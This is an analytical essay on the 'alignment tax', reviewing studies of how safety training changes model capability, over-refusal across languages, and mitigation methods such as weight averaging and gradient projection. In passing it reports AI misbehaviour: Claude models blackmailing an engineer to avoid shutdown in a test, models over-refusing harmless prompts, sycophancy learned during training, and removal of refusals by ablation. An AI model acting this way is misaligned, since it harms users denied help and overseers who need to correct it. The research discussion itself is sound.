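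The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly on two mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and one science benchmark (GPQA). The last column shows the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that it answered harmfully, as judged by another model.

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
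| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training made the model much better at mathematics and science but also much more likely to answer harmful questions. DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but the average score fell by 31 points, and the model did worse on all three tests than before its reasoning training. It solved 12 of the 30 AIME problems before DirectRefusal and 4 after. SafeChain lowered the average by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the harmful questions.

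A plausible explanation is that DirectRefusal taught the model to stop reasoning after one sentence, even on harmless mathematics questions. But Huang and colleagues don't report how long the model's reasoning was on the mathematics problems, and they didn't train a comparison model on 1,000 harmless examples with equally short reasoning. Without this comparison, it's hard to tell whether the model lost its ability because it learned to refuse, because it learned to reason briefly, or because almost any narrow training would have had the same effect.

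Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen model, this time testing reasoning only with GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 51% to 42%. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled the way the smaller model already reasoned.

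The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between reasoning and safety. LIMO's result doesn't support that conclusion, because the training made it worse at reasoning without making it safer. It's also hard to see why a model would have to get worse at mathematics to refuse harmful requests, since a mathematics problem contains nothing to refuse.

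Other results also suggest that the size of the loss depends on the method. The paper that introduced SafeChain had reported that it made models safer and even raised their scores on some reasoning tests, which Huang and colleagues' results contradict. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a later experiment in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. If that result holds, the damage from DirectRefusal may come less from its short thoughts than from the repetition of one identical thought 1,000 times.

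*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that training on safety data will "inevitably" cause. This definition assumes that the loss always occurs, though the survey also says that existing remedies make it slight. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts a tax only if the reasoning score falls, which leaves open whether safety training causes one. It proposes using reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards to make a reasoning model safer without lowering its general capability. If this works reliably, the loss is not inevitable.

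### Refusing harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is meant to make it worse at fulfilling them, but it inevitably makes the model refuse some legitimate requests too, because people with different intentions can ask the same question. A historian and a bomb-maker might both ask how people made homemade explosives in past conflicts. As long as the model can't tell them apart, it must either sometimes help the bomb-maker or sometimes turn away the historian.

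Other refusals are mistakes. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that they are harmful, but gave an overview of how to make a bomb. After further training, it suggested shops for the cigarettes and refused to help with the bomb. OpenAI made this change partly by rewarding the model for answering safe requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. Better training can therefore reduce both kinds of error.

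Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, studied whether safety training hurts users of some languages more than others. They took 300 English prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, such as "how do I kill a Python process?" (a question about stopping a computer program), and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

For each of four openly available models, another AI model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the aligned version or a version with its refusals removed gave the more helpful answer. The refusals were removed by ablation, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, then edits the parameters so that the model can no longer use this direction. Ablation involves no further training.

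Yoon and colleagues use the ablated version's win rate to measure how much safety training lowers performance. If the judge had no overall preference, the win rate would be 50%.

| Model | English (%) | Average of the five other languages (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 37 | +19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28 | 39 | +11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| Qwen3 32B (without reasoning) | 57 | 47 | −10 |

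Yoon and colleagues conclude that making a model safer consistently lowers its performance more for people who don't use English. The difference is large for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, but it is close to zero for Llama 3.3 and reversed for Qwen3.

They explain Qwen3's result by saying that its safety training often fails to take effect outside English, but their figures give little support for this. Qwen3 gave unsafe responses to 3–10% of harmful prompts in the six languages, compared with 75–79% after ablation, so its safety training clearly worked in all of them.

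For Gemma 3, many of the extra losses were refusals. On the hardest set of prompts, it refused 22% in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while the ablated version refused none in either language. Both sets were translations of the same harmless prompts, so the extra refusals in Vietnamese can't be necessary for refusing harmful requests.

Refusals explain only part of the lower performance. On an easier set of prompts, Gemma 3 refused 1% in English and 6% in Korean, but the ablated version's win rate was 7.5% in English and 33% in Korean. When both versions answered, the judge mostly preferred the one that gave more practical detail or covered more of the subject. Aligned models can therefore give less useful answers to prompts that look dangerous, even when they don't refuse.

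Several checks suggest that the differences between languages are real. On prompts that don't look dangerous, the gap shrank from 19 points to 6 for Gemma 3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5. About two-thirds of each gap remained when Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with the judge on the better answer 88–93% of the time when neither called it a tie.

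The ablated baseline is less suitable for measuring the overall tax. In most cases the ablated version's win rate was below 50%, so the judge preferred the aligned version. Most of these taxes are therefore negative against this baseline, though Yoon and colleagues call all of them costs.

Part of the reason is that ablation itself damages the models. On a set of ordinary multilingual tests, it lowered the average scores of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 by almost 4 points, and those of Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 by less than 1. But this damage doesn't explain the gap between languages for Gemma 3, because it was slightly greater in the other five languages than in English, which should have made the gap smaller.

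Ablation also leaves most effects of the original training in place, so the comparison shows how the refusal mechanism affects responses to borderline requests but provides little evidence about forgetting or calibration.

To check the method, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 base model on the same 60,000 examples of instructions and answers. They mixed in 20,000 more examples of the same kind for one version, and 20,000 examples of safety training in English for the other. In English, the judge preferred the version without safety training 58% of the time, which is a positive tax measured against a baseline that had not been ablated. In the four other languages they could test, the judge preferred that version only 42% of the time on average.

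This matches the pattern in the released Qwen3, but Yoon and colleagues had the resources to train only one family of models. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the gaps in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, on which the main conclusion depends. The safety examples were also all in English, which could by itself explain why performance fell most in English.

### From small open models to frontier systems

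The size of the losses Huang and colleagues found probably doesn't carry over to the strongest commercial models. Their DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight graphics processors and used a single kind of example. They describe their procedure as a simplified version of how DeepSeek made its R1 model. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning in its final stage to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Huang and colleagues say their findings may not apply to safety training by reinforcement learning.

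Alignment training can lower the performance of large models too. InstructGPT's benchmark scores fell even at 175 billion parameters, and GPT-4, one of the strongest models of its time, became less well calibrated. But GPT-4's average exam score didn't fall, and some larger models have gained from alignment training where smaller ones lost. A percentage loss measured on a 32-billion-parameter model is therefore a poor guide to the tax on a much more capable one.

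Outside researchers can rarely measure that tax themselves because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, companies don't publish their helpful-only models, and outsiders can't ablate a model without access to its parameters. For most frontier systems, outsiders can compare performance before and after alignment training only if the developer publishes the results, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, or gives them access to an earlier version.

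## Training methods that remove most of the loss

Most of the losses from alignment training are side effects, so developers can try to prevent them while keeping the alignment. Sun and colleagues compared four ways of doing this. They started from the safety training of Llama 3.1 8B described earlier, and ran the same training on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B.

In the table, a higher StrongREJECT score means the model gives less help with harmful requests. The tax is the average number of points lost on the six tests of general capability.

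| Training | Llama: StrongREJECT | Llama: tax | Qwen: StrongREJECT | Qwen: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | – | 44.8 | – |
| Safety training alone | 97.3 | 2.3 | 90.5 | 3.3 |
| With general examples mixed in | 71.4 | 2.8 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| With low-rank updates | 96.6 | 3.7 | 95.5 | 4.5 |
| With weight averaging | 77.3 | 0.6 | 66.7 | 1.5 |
| With gradient projection | 94.8 | 0.6 | 87.4 | 1.2 |

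Averaging and projection both removed more than half of the tax, but averaging lost about half of the safety gain, while projection kept over 90% of it. Sun and colleagues invented this version of projection, so they had more reason to tune it well than to tune the other methods.

### Mixing in old data and penalising drift

The most obvious remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, which means continuing to train the model on the old material while it learns the new. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT. During reinforcement learning, it adjusted the model to maximise a sum of three terms:

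reward − β × drift + γ × fit to pretraining text

The reward is the reward model's score for an answer. Drift measures how far the model's answers have moved from the starting model's, and fit measures how well the model still predicts GPT-3's original training text. OpenAI chose the weights on drift (β) and fit (γ). The fit term recovered most of the lost benchmark performance, but raising β did not.

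Rehearsal did much worse in Sun and colleagues' comparison. They mixed 10,000 general instructions and answers from a public dataset into their 10,000 safety examples. Llama's score on short factual questions rose from its original 1.9 to 3.5, but its score on MMLU's exam questions fell by 3.6 points, and it learned much less about refusing. The added examples were longer, so the model processed six times as much text, and training took about four hours instead of two.

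OpenAI rehearsed GPT-3 on text from its original training data, whereas Sun and colleagues used examples from another source on models that Meta and Alibaba had already fine-tuned. If those examples were worse than the models' earlier training data, training on them could have lowered the scores by itself. Companies rarely publish their pretraining data, so outsiders often can't use it for rehearsal as OpenAI did.

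Replaying pretraining data during RLHF may not be enough to prevent the loss, even when the original data is available. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this on OpenLLaMA 3B, a small model whose pretraining data is public. They replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, but weight averaging still did better on two of three benchmarks. They suspect this is because the replayed text covered only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

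Developers can also restrain the model instead of reminding it. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one over the new model's answers. Suppose a model used to refuse a harmful request 20% of the time and now refuses 99% of the time. If it has only one way to refuse and one way to comply, its drift on this request is

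0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.20) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.80) ≈ 1.5

This penalty is large for the change the developer wanted, but as with InstructGPT, it does little to protect abilities that the training never uses.

An experiment in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) fits this account. It used reinforcement learning to train models to refuse harmful requests, with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the models became much safer but lost a lot of general ability. With it, they kept their general ability, but their safety improved much less. The penalty presumably protected general ability here by keeping all changes to the model small.

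Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also limits the kinds of change that training can make, by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones. It did not prevent losses in Sun and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen in two stages, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 64 to 52 without LoRA and to 29 with it.

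### Averaging the model before and after

Weight averaging happens after training is finished. If θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before RLHF and θ for its parameters afterwards, the averaged model is

(1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ

with α between 0 and 1. A parameter that was 2 before RLHF and 3 afterwards becomes 2.2 when α is 0.2. The developer can try several values of α without training the model again.

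Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA to follow instructions and then used RLHF to make it more helpful and harmless. OpenLLaMA wrote several answers to each request, a reward model picked the best one, and OpenLLaMA learned to imitate it. As its reward rose, it got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

They then compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, LoRA and several other methods. All of these reduced forgetting but also reduced the reward. For a given reward, averaging preserved more of the old abilities than nearly any other method.

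There is no obvious reason why the midpoint between two working models should also work. Lin and colleagues explain it with a simplified theory in which a model recognises things by combining many weak clues, or features, each of which sometimes fails. One model might recognise a dog by its shape and another by the texture of its coat. If each clue independently fails 10% of the time, both fail together only 1% of the time, so a model that uses both is more reliable.

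In the theory, each model uses n features, the two models share n₀ of them, and a feature fails with probability p. Averaging helps more when the two tasks are similar than when they are unrelated, and the difference is

F(√2 × (1 − p) × n / √(n + n₀)) − F((1 − p) × √n)

where F is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If the models share no features, the first bracket becomes (1 − p) × √(2n), as if one model had twice as many features. If they share all of them, the two brackets are equal and the difference is zero. Averaging should therefore work best when the models do similar things in different ways. When the tasks have nothing in common, clues for one are useless for the other.

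The theory describes a classifier with a single layer, while a language model has dozens. Still, it suggests that averaging only a language model's early layers should help with both translation and polite conversation, because both need the basic work those layers do, such as representing words. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. As predicted, averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the scores on the old tasks.

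Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version with a separate α for each group of layers. It keeps the average of these values fixed and searches for the combination with the highest reward. On Zephyr 7B, a publicly available chat model, this raised the share of answers that GPT-4 rated above its own from 8.1% to 9.3%. The reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These figures compare the averaged model with the aligned model before averaging, so they don't measure how much tax was left. Lin and colleagues say their method has not fully eliminated it.

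Sun and colleagues' results for averaging look worse, probably because they measured refusals. A model may still give helpful answers after averaging slightly weakens its preference for them, but weakening its tendency to refuse means that it complies with some harmful requests.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

Projection changes the direction in which a model's parameters move during training. The model's loss on a set of examples measures how badly it does on them. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient.

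In a model with only two parameters, the next step of safety training might add 3 to the first and subtract 1 from the second, written as (3, −1). If the gradient of the loss on mathematics is (1, 1), raising either parameter by 1 raises that loss by 1. The safety step would therefore raise it by 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2.

To avoid this, the developer finds how much of the step points in the direction (1, 1):

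(3 × 1 + (−1) × 1) / (1² + 1²) = 1

Subtracting 1 × (1, 1) from (3, −1) leaves a new step of (2, −2), which changes the mathematics loss by 2 − 2 = 0. The original step follows the safety gradient exactly, so it would lower the safety loss by 3² + 1² = 10. The new step lowers it by 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−2) = 8. The model therefore gets 80% of the safety improvement and, on this calculation, its mathematics doesn't get worse.

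The result depends on how much the two goals conflict. If the safety step had been (3, 3), projection would have reduced it to (0, 0), and the model would have learned nothing about safety. Projection can also remove benefits to mathematics. A safety step of (−3, 1) would improve the model's mathematics, but projection changes it to (−2, 2), which leaves the mathematics unchanged. A developer who hopes for a negative tax might therefore want to use projection only when the safety step would harm mathematics.

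Sun and colleagues apply the same calculation to billions of parameters. They calculate one gradient from examples of helpful answers and another from examples of truthful ones, using up to 200 examples of each. They turn these into two perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂, and replace the safety gradient g with

g − (g · u₁) u₁ − (g · u₂) u₂

where g · u₁ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. They prove that, among all the directions that leave both reference losses unchanged, this one lowers the safety loss fastest.

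The proof is "first-order", meaning it treats the loss as a flat slope, but real losses curve. Suppose the mathematics loss in the example is really a + b + 0.1 × (a − b)², where a and b are the two parameters and both start at 0. Its gradient at the start is still (1, 1), but the "harmless" step (2, −2) raises the loss by 0.1 × 4² = 1.6. A step one-tenth as long raises it by only 0.016. Developers therefore have to take small steps and keep recalculating the gradient. When Sun and colleagues calculated the gradient only once, Qwen's score on short factual questions fell from 3.3 to 1.5, about as low as with no projection. When they recalculated it every five steps, the score didn't fall.

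The guarantee is also limited to the chosen reference data. Suppose the two-parameter model can also translate, and the gradient of its translation loss is (1, −1). The original step would have raised this loss by 3 + 1 = 4, and the projected step raises it by 2 + 2 = 4, so projection does not protect translation.

Something similar seems to have happened to Qwen's exam knowledge. In the two-stage training, projection brought its score for following precise instructions back from 52 to 64, almost exactly where it started. But its MMLU score fell from 73.5 to 70.6 with projection, compared with 72.1 without it. The helpful and truthful answers in the reference data evidently did not cover everything MMLU tests.

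Niu and colleagues use a different kind of projection, based on the signals inside the model instead of the gradient of a loss. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. They ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the model and recorded the inputs to each layer, K. If safety training changes the weights by Δ, and Δ × K = 0, then

(W + Δ) × K = W × K

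and the layer's output for those examples stays the same. For instance, if a layer has two inputs and the second is always zero during mathematics, training can change the second weight as much as it likes without affecting mathematics. Harmful requests that do use the second input will get a different response.

This guarantee holds for changes of any size, so it avoids the problem of curvature. But in practice hardly any direction is completely unused, so Niu and colleagues also allow changes in directions that the examples use only slightly. A new mathematics problem may also use a direction that none of the 1,000 examples did. The proof covers only the recorded inputs, so Niu and colleagues go too far in claiming to have proved that the method preserves a model's core capabilities.

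The measured losses are still very small. The table gives the results for the two trained models. SORRY-Bench and HarmBench scores are the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Test | Llama 3 8B: before | After | Qwen2.5 7B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
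| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

The average tax across the seven capability tests is 0.6 points for Llama and −0.2 points for Qwen. An earlier method, W-DOOR, made Qwen refuse slightly more of the SORRY-Bench requests, but Qwen's GSM8K score fell by 24 points.

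Niu and colleagues also varied the number of recorded examples from 500 to 2,000. With more examples, the models kept more of their general ability but were less safe, because fewer directions were left for safety training to use. Trying to protect every ability this way might leave no room to teach the model anything.

### Changing what the model learns from

The methods described so far try to limit the damage from late training. A developer could also teach aligned behaviour earlier, while the model is still learning everything else, so that later training has less to overwrite.

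*Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers wrote questions that put an AI in a high-stakes situation and offered it an aligned and a misaligned action, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to the AI itself. They then had other models write millions of documents, including news articles, lectures and stories, in which AIs faced similar situations and behaved well. These documents made up about 1% of the pretraining text.

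The base model trained only on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on the new documents. On questions without matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The difference persisted after post-training, with rates of 34% and 9% when both models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

*Alignment Pretraining* calls the loss in capabilities a "minimal safety tax", which slightly understates it. The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%, and scores on two of them, covering elementary science and everyday physical reasoning, fell by 11 points each. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training improved alignment nearly as much and lowered the average only to 47%, though the MMLU score dropped from 53% to 47%. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on a top-end GPU, so the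 researchers couldn't repeat the runs to measure how much scores vary by chance, and some of the loss may be noise.

Anthropic has used related methods on Claude, its commercial model. In a test with a fictional scenario, earlier versions sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and with about three times as much of this data it fell to around 1%.

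Another dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice, did as well with one twenty-eighth of that larger amount of text. Separately, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A smaller dataset might disturb a model's other abilities less, but neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports capability scores. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. These models are competitive commercial products, so the training can't have ruined them. But Anthropic changed many other things between versions, and the resulting improvements could easily hide a tax of a few points.

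### Less encouraging results

A developer may also have the reverse problem of teaching an aligned model a new skill without damaging its alignment. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods for doing this in *Selective Generalization* (2025), including data mixing, a KL penalty and gradient projection. They found a consistent trade-off between learning the skill and staying aligned.

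In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 8B to give harmful medical advice, which tends to make a model misbehave on other subjects too. They tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine using about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these examples into the training data didn't protect the model's general alignment. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned less of the medical task.

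A KL penalty was one of the two best methods, which seems to contradict Niu and colleagues' results. But Niu and colleagues penalised drift on the harmful requests, where they wanted the model to change, while Azarbal and colleagues penalised it only on examples of good behaviour that they wanted to preserve.

The other experiment trained a smaller model, Gemma 2B, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine. Gradient projection gave the best balance here, though the results varied a lot between runs.

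The protective examples in this experiment showed the model correcting users about capital cities, but the model still agreed with wrong answers about common divisors. Only examples about common divisors prevented that. Reference data has the same weakness, which is more worrying for alignment than for mathematics because a developer can list most of the abilities that customers pay for, but not every situation in which a model might misbehave.

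The researchers made these experiments hard on purpose. The new task taught the behaviour they were trying to contain, and they kept the protective data scarce and narrow. Niu and colleagues had an easier problem, because refusals have little to do with mathematics. The trade-off is likely to be worst where the aligned and misaligned versions of a skill are hard to tell apart, as with honest persuasion and manipulation.

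### What a near-zero tax means

Where these papers report little or no tax, they could not measure a loss on the benchmarks they used, for the kind of alignment they taught. Niu and colleagues' GSM8K scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a real loss of half a point would be too small to detect. The papers also do not test for several losses described in the previous section: worse calibration, less varied answers, and more refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous. A model could become much too cautious and still get the same score in mathematics.

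Like Sun and colleagues, Niu and colleagues started from models already trained as assistants, so the near-zero figure measures how much capability is lost when a fairly safe model is made safer. The figure comes from models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

A model that scores well on an alignment test may behave well only in situations like those in the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations unlike those it had trained on, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. If a developer had measured the alignment tax on Sonnet 4.5 and found none, that result would have applied only to the training needed to pass the test. Broader alignment might have carried a larger tax.

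## How alignment training raises performance

Alignment training can also make a model better at its tasks. It can bring out abilities the model already had, reward sound work where a cruder score would reward luck or cheating, and teach the model to infer what people want. Training runs usually combine several aims, so better performance afterwards doesn't show that the alignment part caused it.

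### Bringing out existing abilities

A base model continues a text in a likely way. Much of the code on the internet contains bugs, so the model may write buggy code even when it could write correct code. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation.

The simplest way to do this is with a prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each request to a model, in which an AI assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate.

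Askell and colleagues tried the prompt on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python functions, it significantly lowered the smaller models' scores but noticeably raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. They think the prompt's length hurt the small models' performance. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size.

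Part of the coding gain may have had little to do with the assistant's good character. In the prompted version of the test, but not the unprompted one, the assistant introduced its code by claiming that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. Correct code is more likely to follow that claim, so even a model with no tendency to be helpful might write better code after it.

A year later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar pattern with actual training. They used RLHF to make models of the same seven sizes helpful and harmless, then tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters did worse than before on a wide range of tests. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained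 no worked examples, and performed about the same as before when it contained some.

The second result suggests that the gain was mostly elicitation. Worked examples show a base model what the task is. If the trained model's advantage disappears once both models have the examples, training probably taught it to recognise the task rather than giving it new knowledge. The large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, so a better grasp of the instructions wouldn't help much.

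Bai and colleagues suggest two reasons why size mattered. Larger models forget less when they learn something new, and the human feedback may have suited them better because most of it came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. If the second reason is important, the threshold of 10 billion parameters partly reflects how they collected their data. The threshold isn't a general limit in any case, since Niu and colleagues later made models with 7 and 8 billion parameters safer with almost no loss of capability, though they started from models that were already assistants.

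### One attempt or a hundred

A model's score on the first attempt can rise because it has learned to solve problems it could never solve before, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Giving the model more attempts helps to distinguish the two explanations.

Suppose a model solves 16% of problems on the first attempt. If it has a 16% chance on every problem, it will solve 94% of them at least once in 16 independent attempts. If it always solves the same 16% and never solves the rest, extra attempts won't help. Training that raises the first-attempt score to 90% may have added very little ability in the first case, but must have added a lot in the second.

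Bai and colleagues ran such a test on code. They took models with extra training on Python and gave them the usual RLHF, in which the human feedback contained hardly any code. They then tested the 52-billion-parameter model, with and without RLHF, on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Each version got between 1 and 100 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed. The RLHF version solved more problems however many attempts were allowed.

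The original model could already write the code, and RLHF was a more permanent way of getting it to do so. When Bai and colleagues gave the original model a prompt with example conversations, a couple of which involved coding, it did slightly better than the RLHF model, and a prompt doesn't change what a model has learned. The results without that prompt look like evidence of new ability because the original model didn't catch up as the number of attempts grew. It should have caught up if RLHF had only made the model more reliable, especially since RLHF tends to make answers less varied.

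The RLHF models' gain over the originals also disappeared when the prompt contained buggy code. A model that had learned to aim for correct code in all circumstances should have had its largest advantage on those prompts.

In a rough comparison by Bai and colleagues, their best RLHF models seemed about as helpful as an earlier model that wrote 64 answers to each request, from which a preference model, their name for a reward model, chose the best. Matching the earlier system with one answer instead of 64 would cut computation by about 98%, a tax of about −98% by Leike's measure. However, alignment work had produced the good answers in both systems. Bai and colleagues had trained the earlier model to behave as if it always had the assistant prompt, and the preference model had learned from people's judgements of helpfulness.

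Elicitation also happens without any attempt at alignment. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a base model into R1-Zero, rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems and for following a simple output format. Training raised the model's first-attempt score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%.

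DeepSeek concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Its base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and strengthen. The starting score of 15.6% is an average over many attempts, so it doesn't show how many problems the base model could solve occasionally. R1-Zero also learned to write much longer answers, so some of the improvement came from using more computation per answer.

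R1-Zero weakens the elicitation argument for a negative alignment tax. A developer who cares only about performance can elicit a model's abilities by rewarding correct answers, without making it honest or harmless.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, people chose the better of two answers to an ordinary request. For harmlessness, people tried to get the model to help with something harmful, such as a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of two answers so that training could steer the model away from it.

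Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, and preference models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance at judging the other. Larger models handled the conflict better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, the smallest preference model became 7.4% less accurate at judging helpfulness, and the largest only 1.5% less.

Bai and colleagues found that too much harmlessness training made their assistant worse. Earlier in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They explain that a model can get a high harmlessness score just by declining to answer, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. The model also learned from their data what to avoid, but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. They partly fixed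 the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

Their benchmark gains come from models trained to be both helpful and harmless, but the helpfulness training is the more likely cause. Learning to answer requests should help with almost any test, while learning to refuse to help plan a bank robbery has no obvious connection with science questions. The coding gains that Askell and colleagues found are a clearer case, because their prompt contained no examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request.

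A more recent comparison comes from DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The table shows its scores before and after the last stage of training, in which DeepSeek trained it for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
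| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1746 | 2029 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| C-SimpleQA (short factual questions in Chinese) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The largest gains were on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, in which another AI model judges which answers users would prefer. Helpfulness training should make users prefer a model's answers, but the ArenaHard score may exaggerate how much it did. DeepSeek made training data for its helpfulness reward model by having one of its own models compare answers using ArenaHard's prompt format, so R1 may have learned partly to write answers that this kind of judge prefers.

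The higher programming rating probably came from reasoning training done alongside alignment. DeepSeek continued to reward correct solutions to reasoning problems throughout this stage and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The table can't isolate the effect of harmlessness training because DeepSeek trained for helpfulness at the same time.

Harmlessness training can improve on an earlier aligned model if it reduces mistaken refusals. In 2024, OpenAI claimed that deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to consider written safety rules before it answers, reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals. This is plausible, since a model that reasons about why a rule exists should be better at distinguishing a question about stopping a computer program from one about killing a person.

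A helpful-only model doesn't refuse harmless requests on safety grounds, so against that baseline, fewer needless refusals would bring the tax closer to zero but not below it. The improvement also depends on the model's ability to reason, which developers mostly train for other purposes. A commenter on AE Studio's *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, published in February 2025, guessed that OpenAI had used the same training method for deliberative alignment as for reasoning in general. If so, an advance in capabilities improved harmlessness, rather than alignment training raising performance.

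### Rewarding sound reasoning

A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, such as two errors that cancel out. This solution gets full marks under outcome supervision, where a developer checks only the final answer. Under process supervision, somebody checks every step, and the solution loses marks at the first mistake.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two reward models at OpenAI. One learned from automatic checks of final answers, and the other from about 800,000 labels in which people marked individual steps as right, wrong or unclear. The researchers taught the base version of GPT-4 to write its solutions one step per line, then generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. Each reward model scored the solutions, and the one it scored highest became the system's answer.

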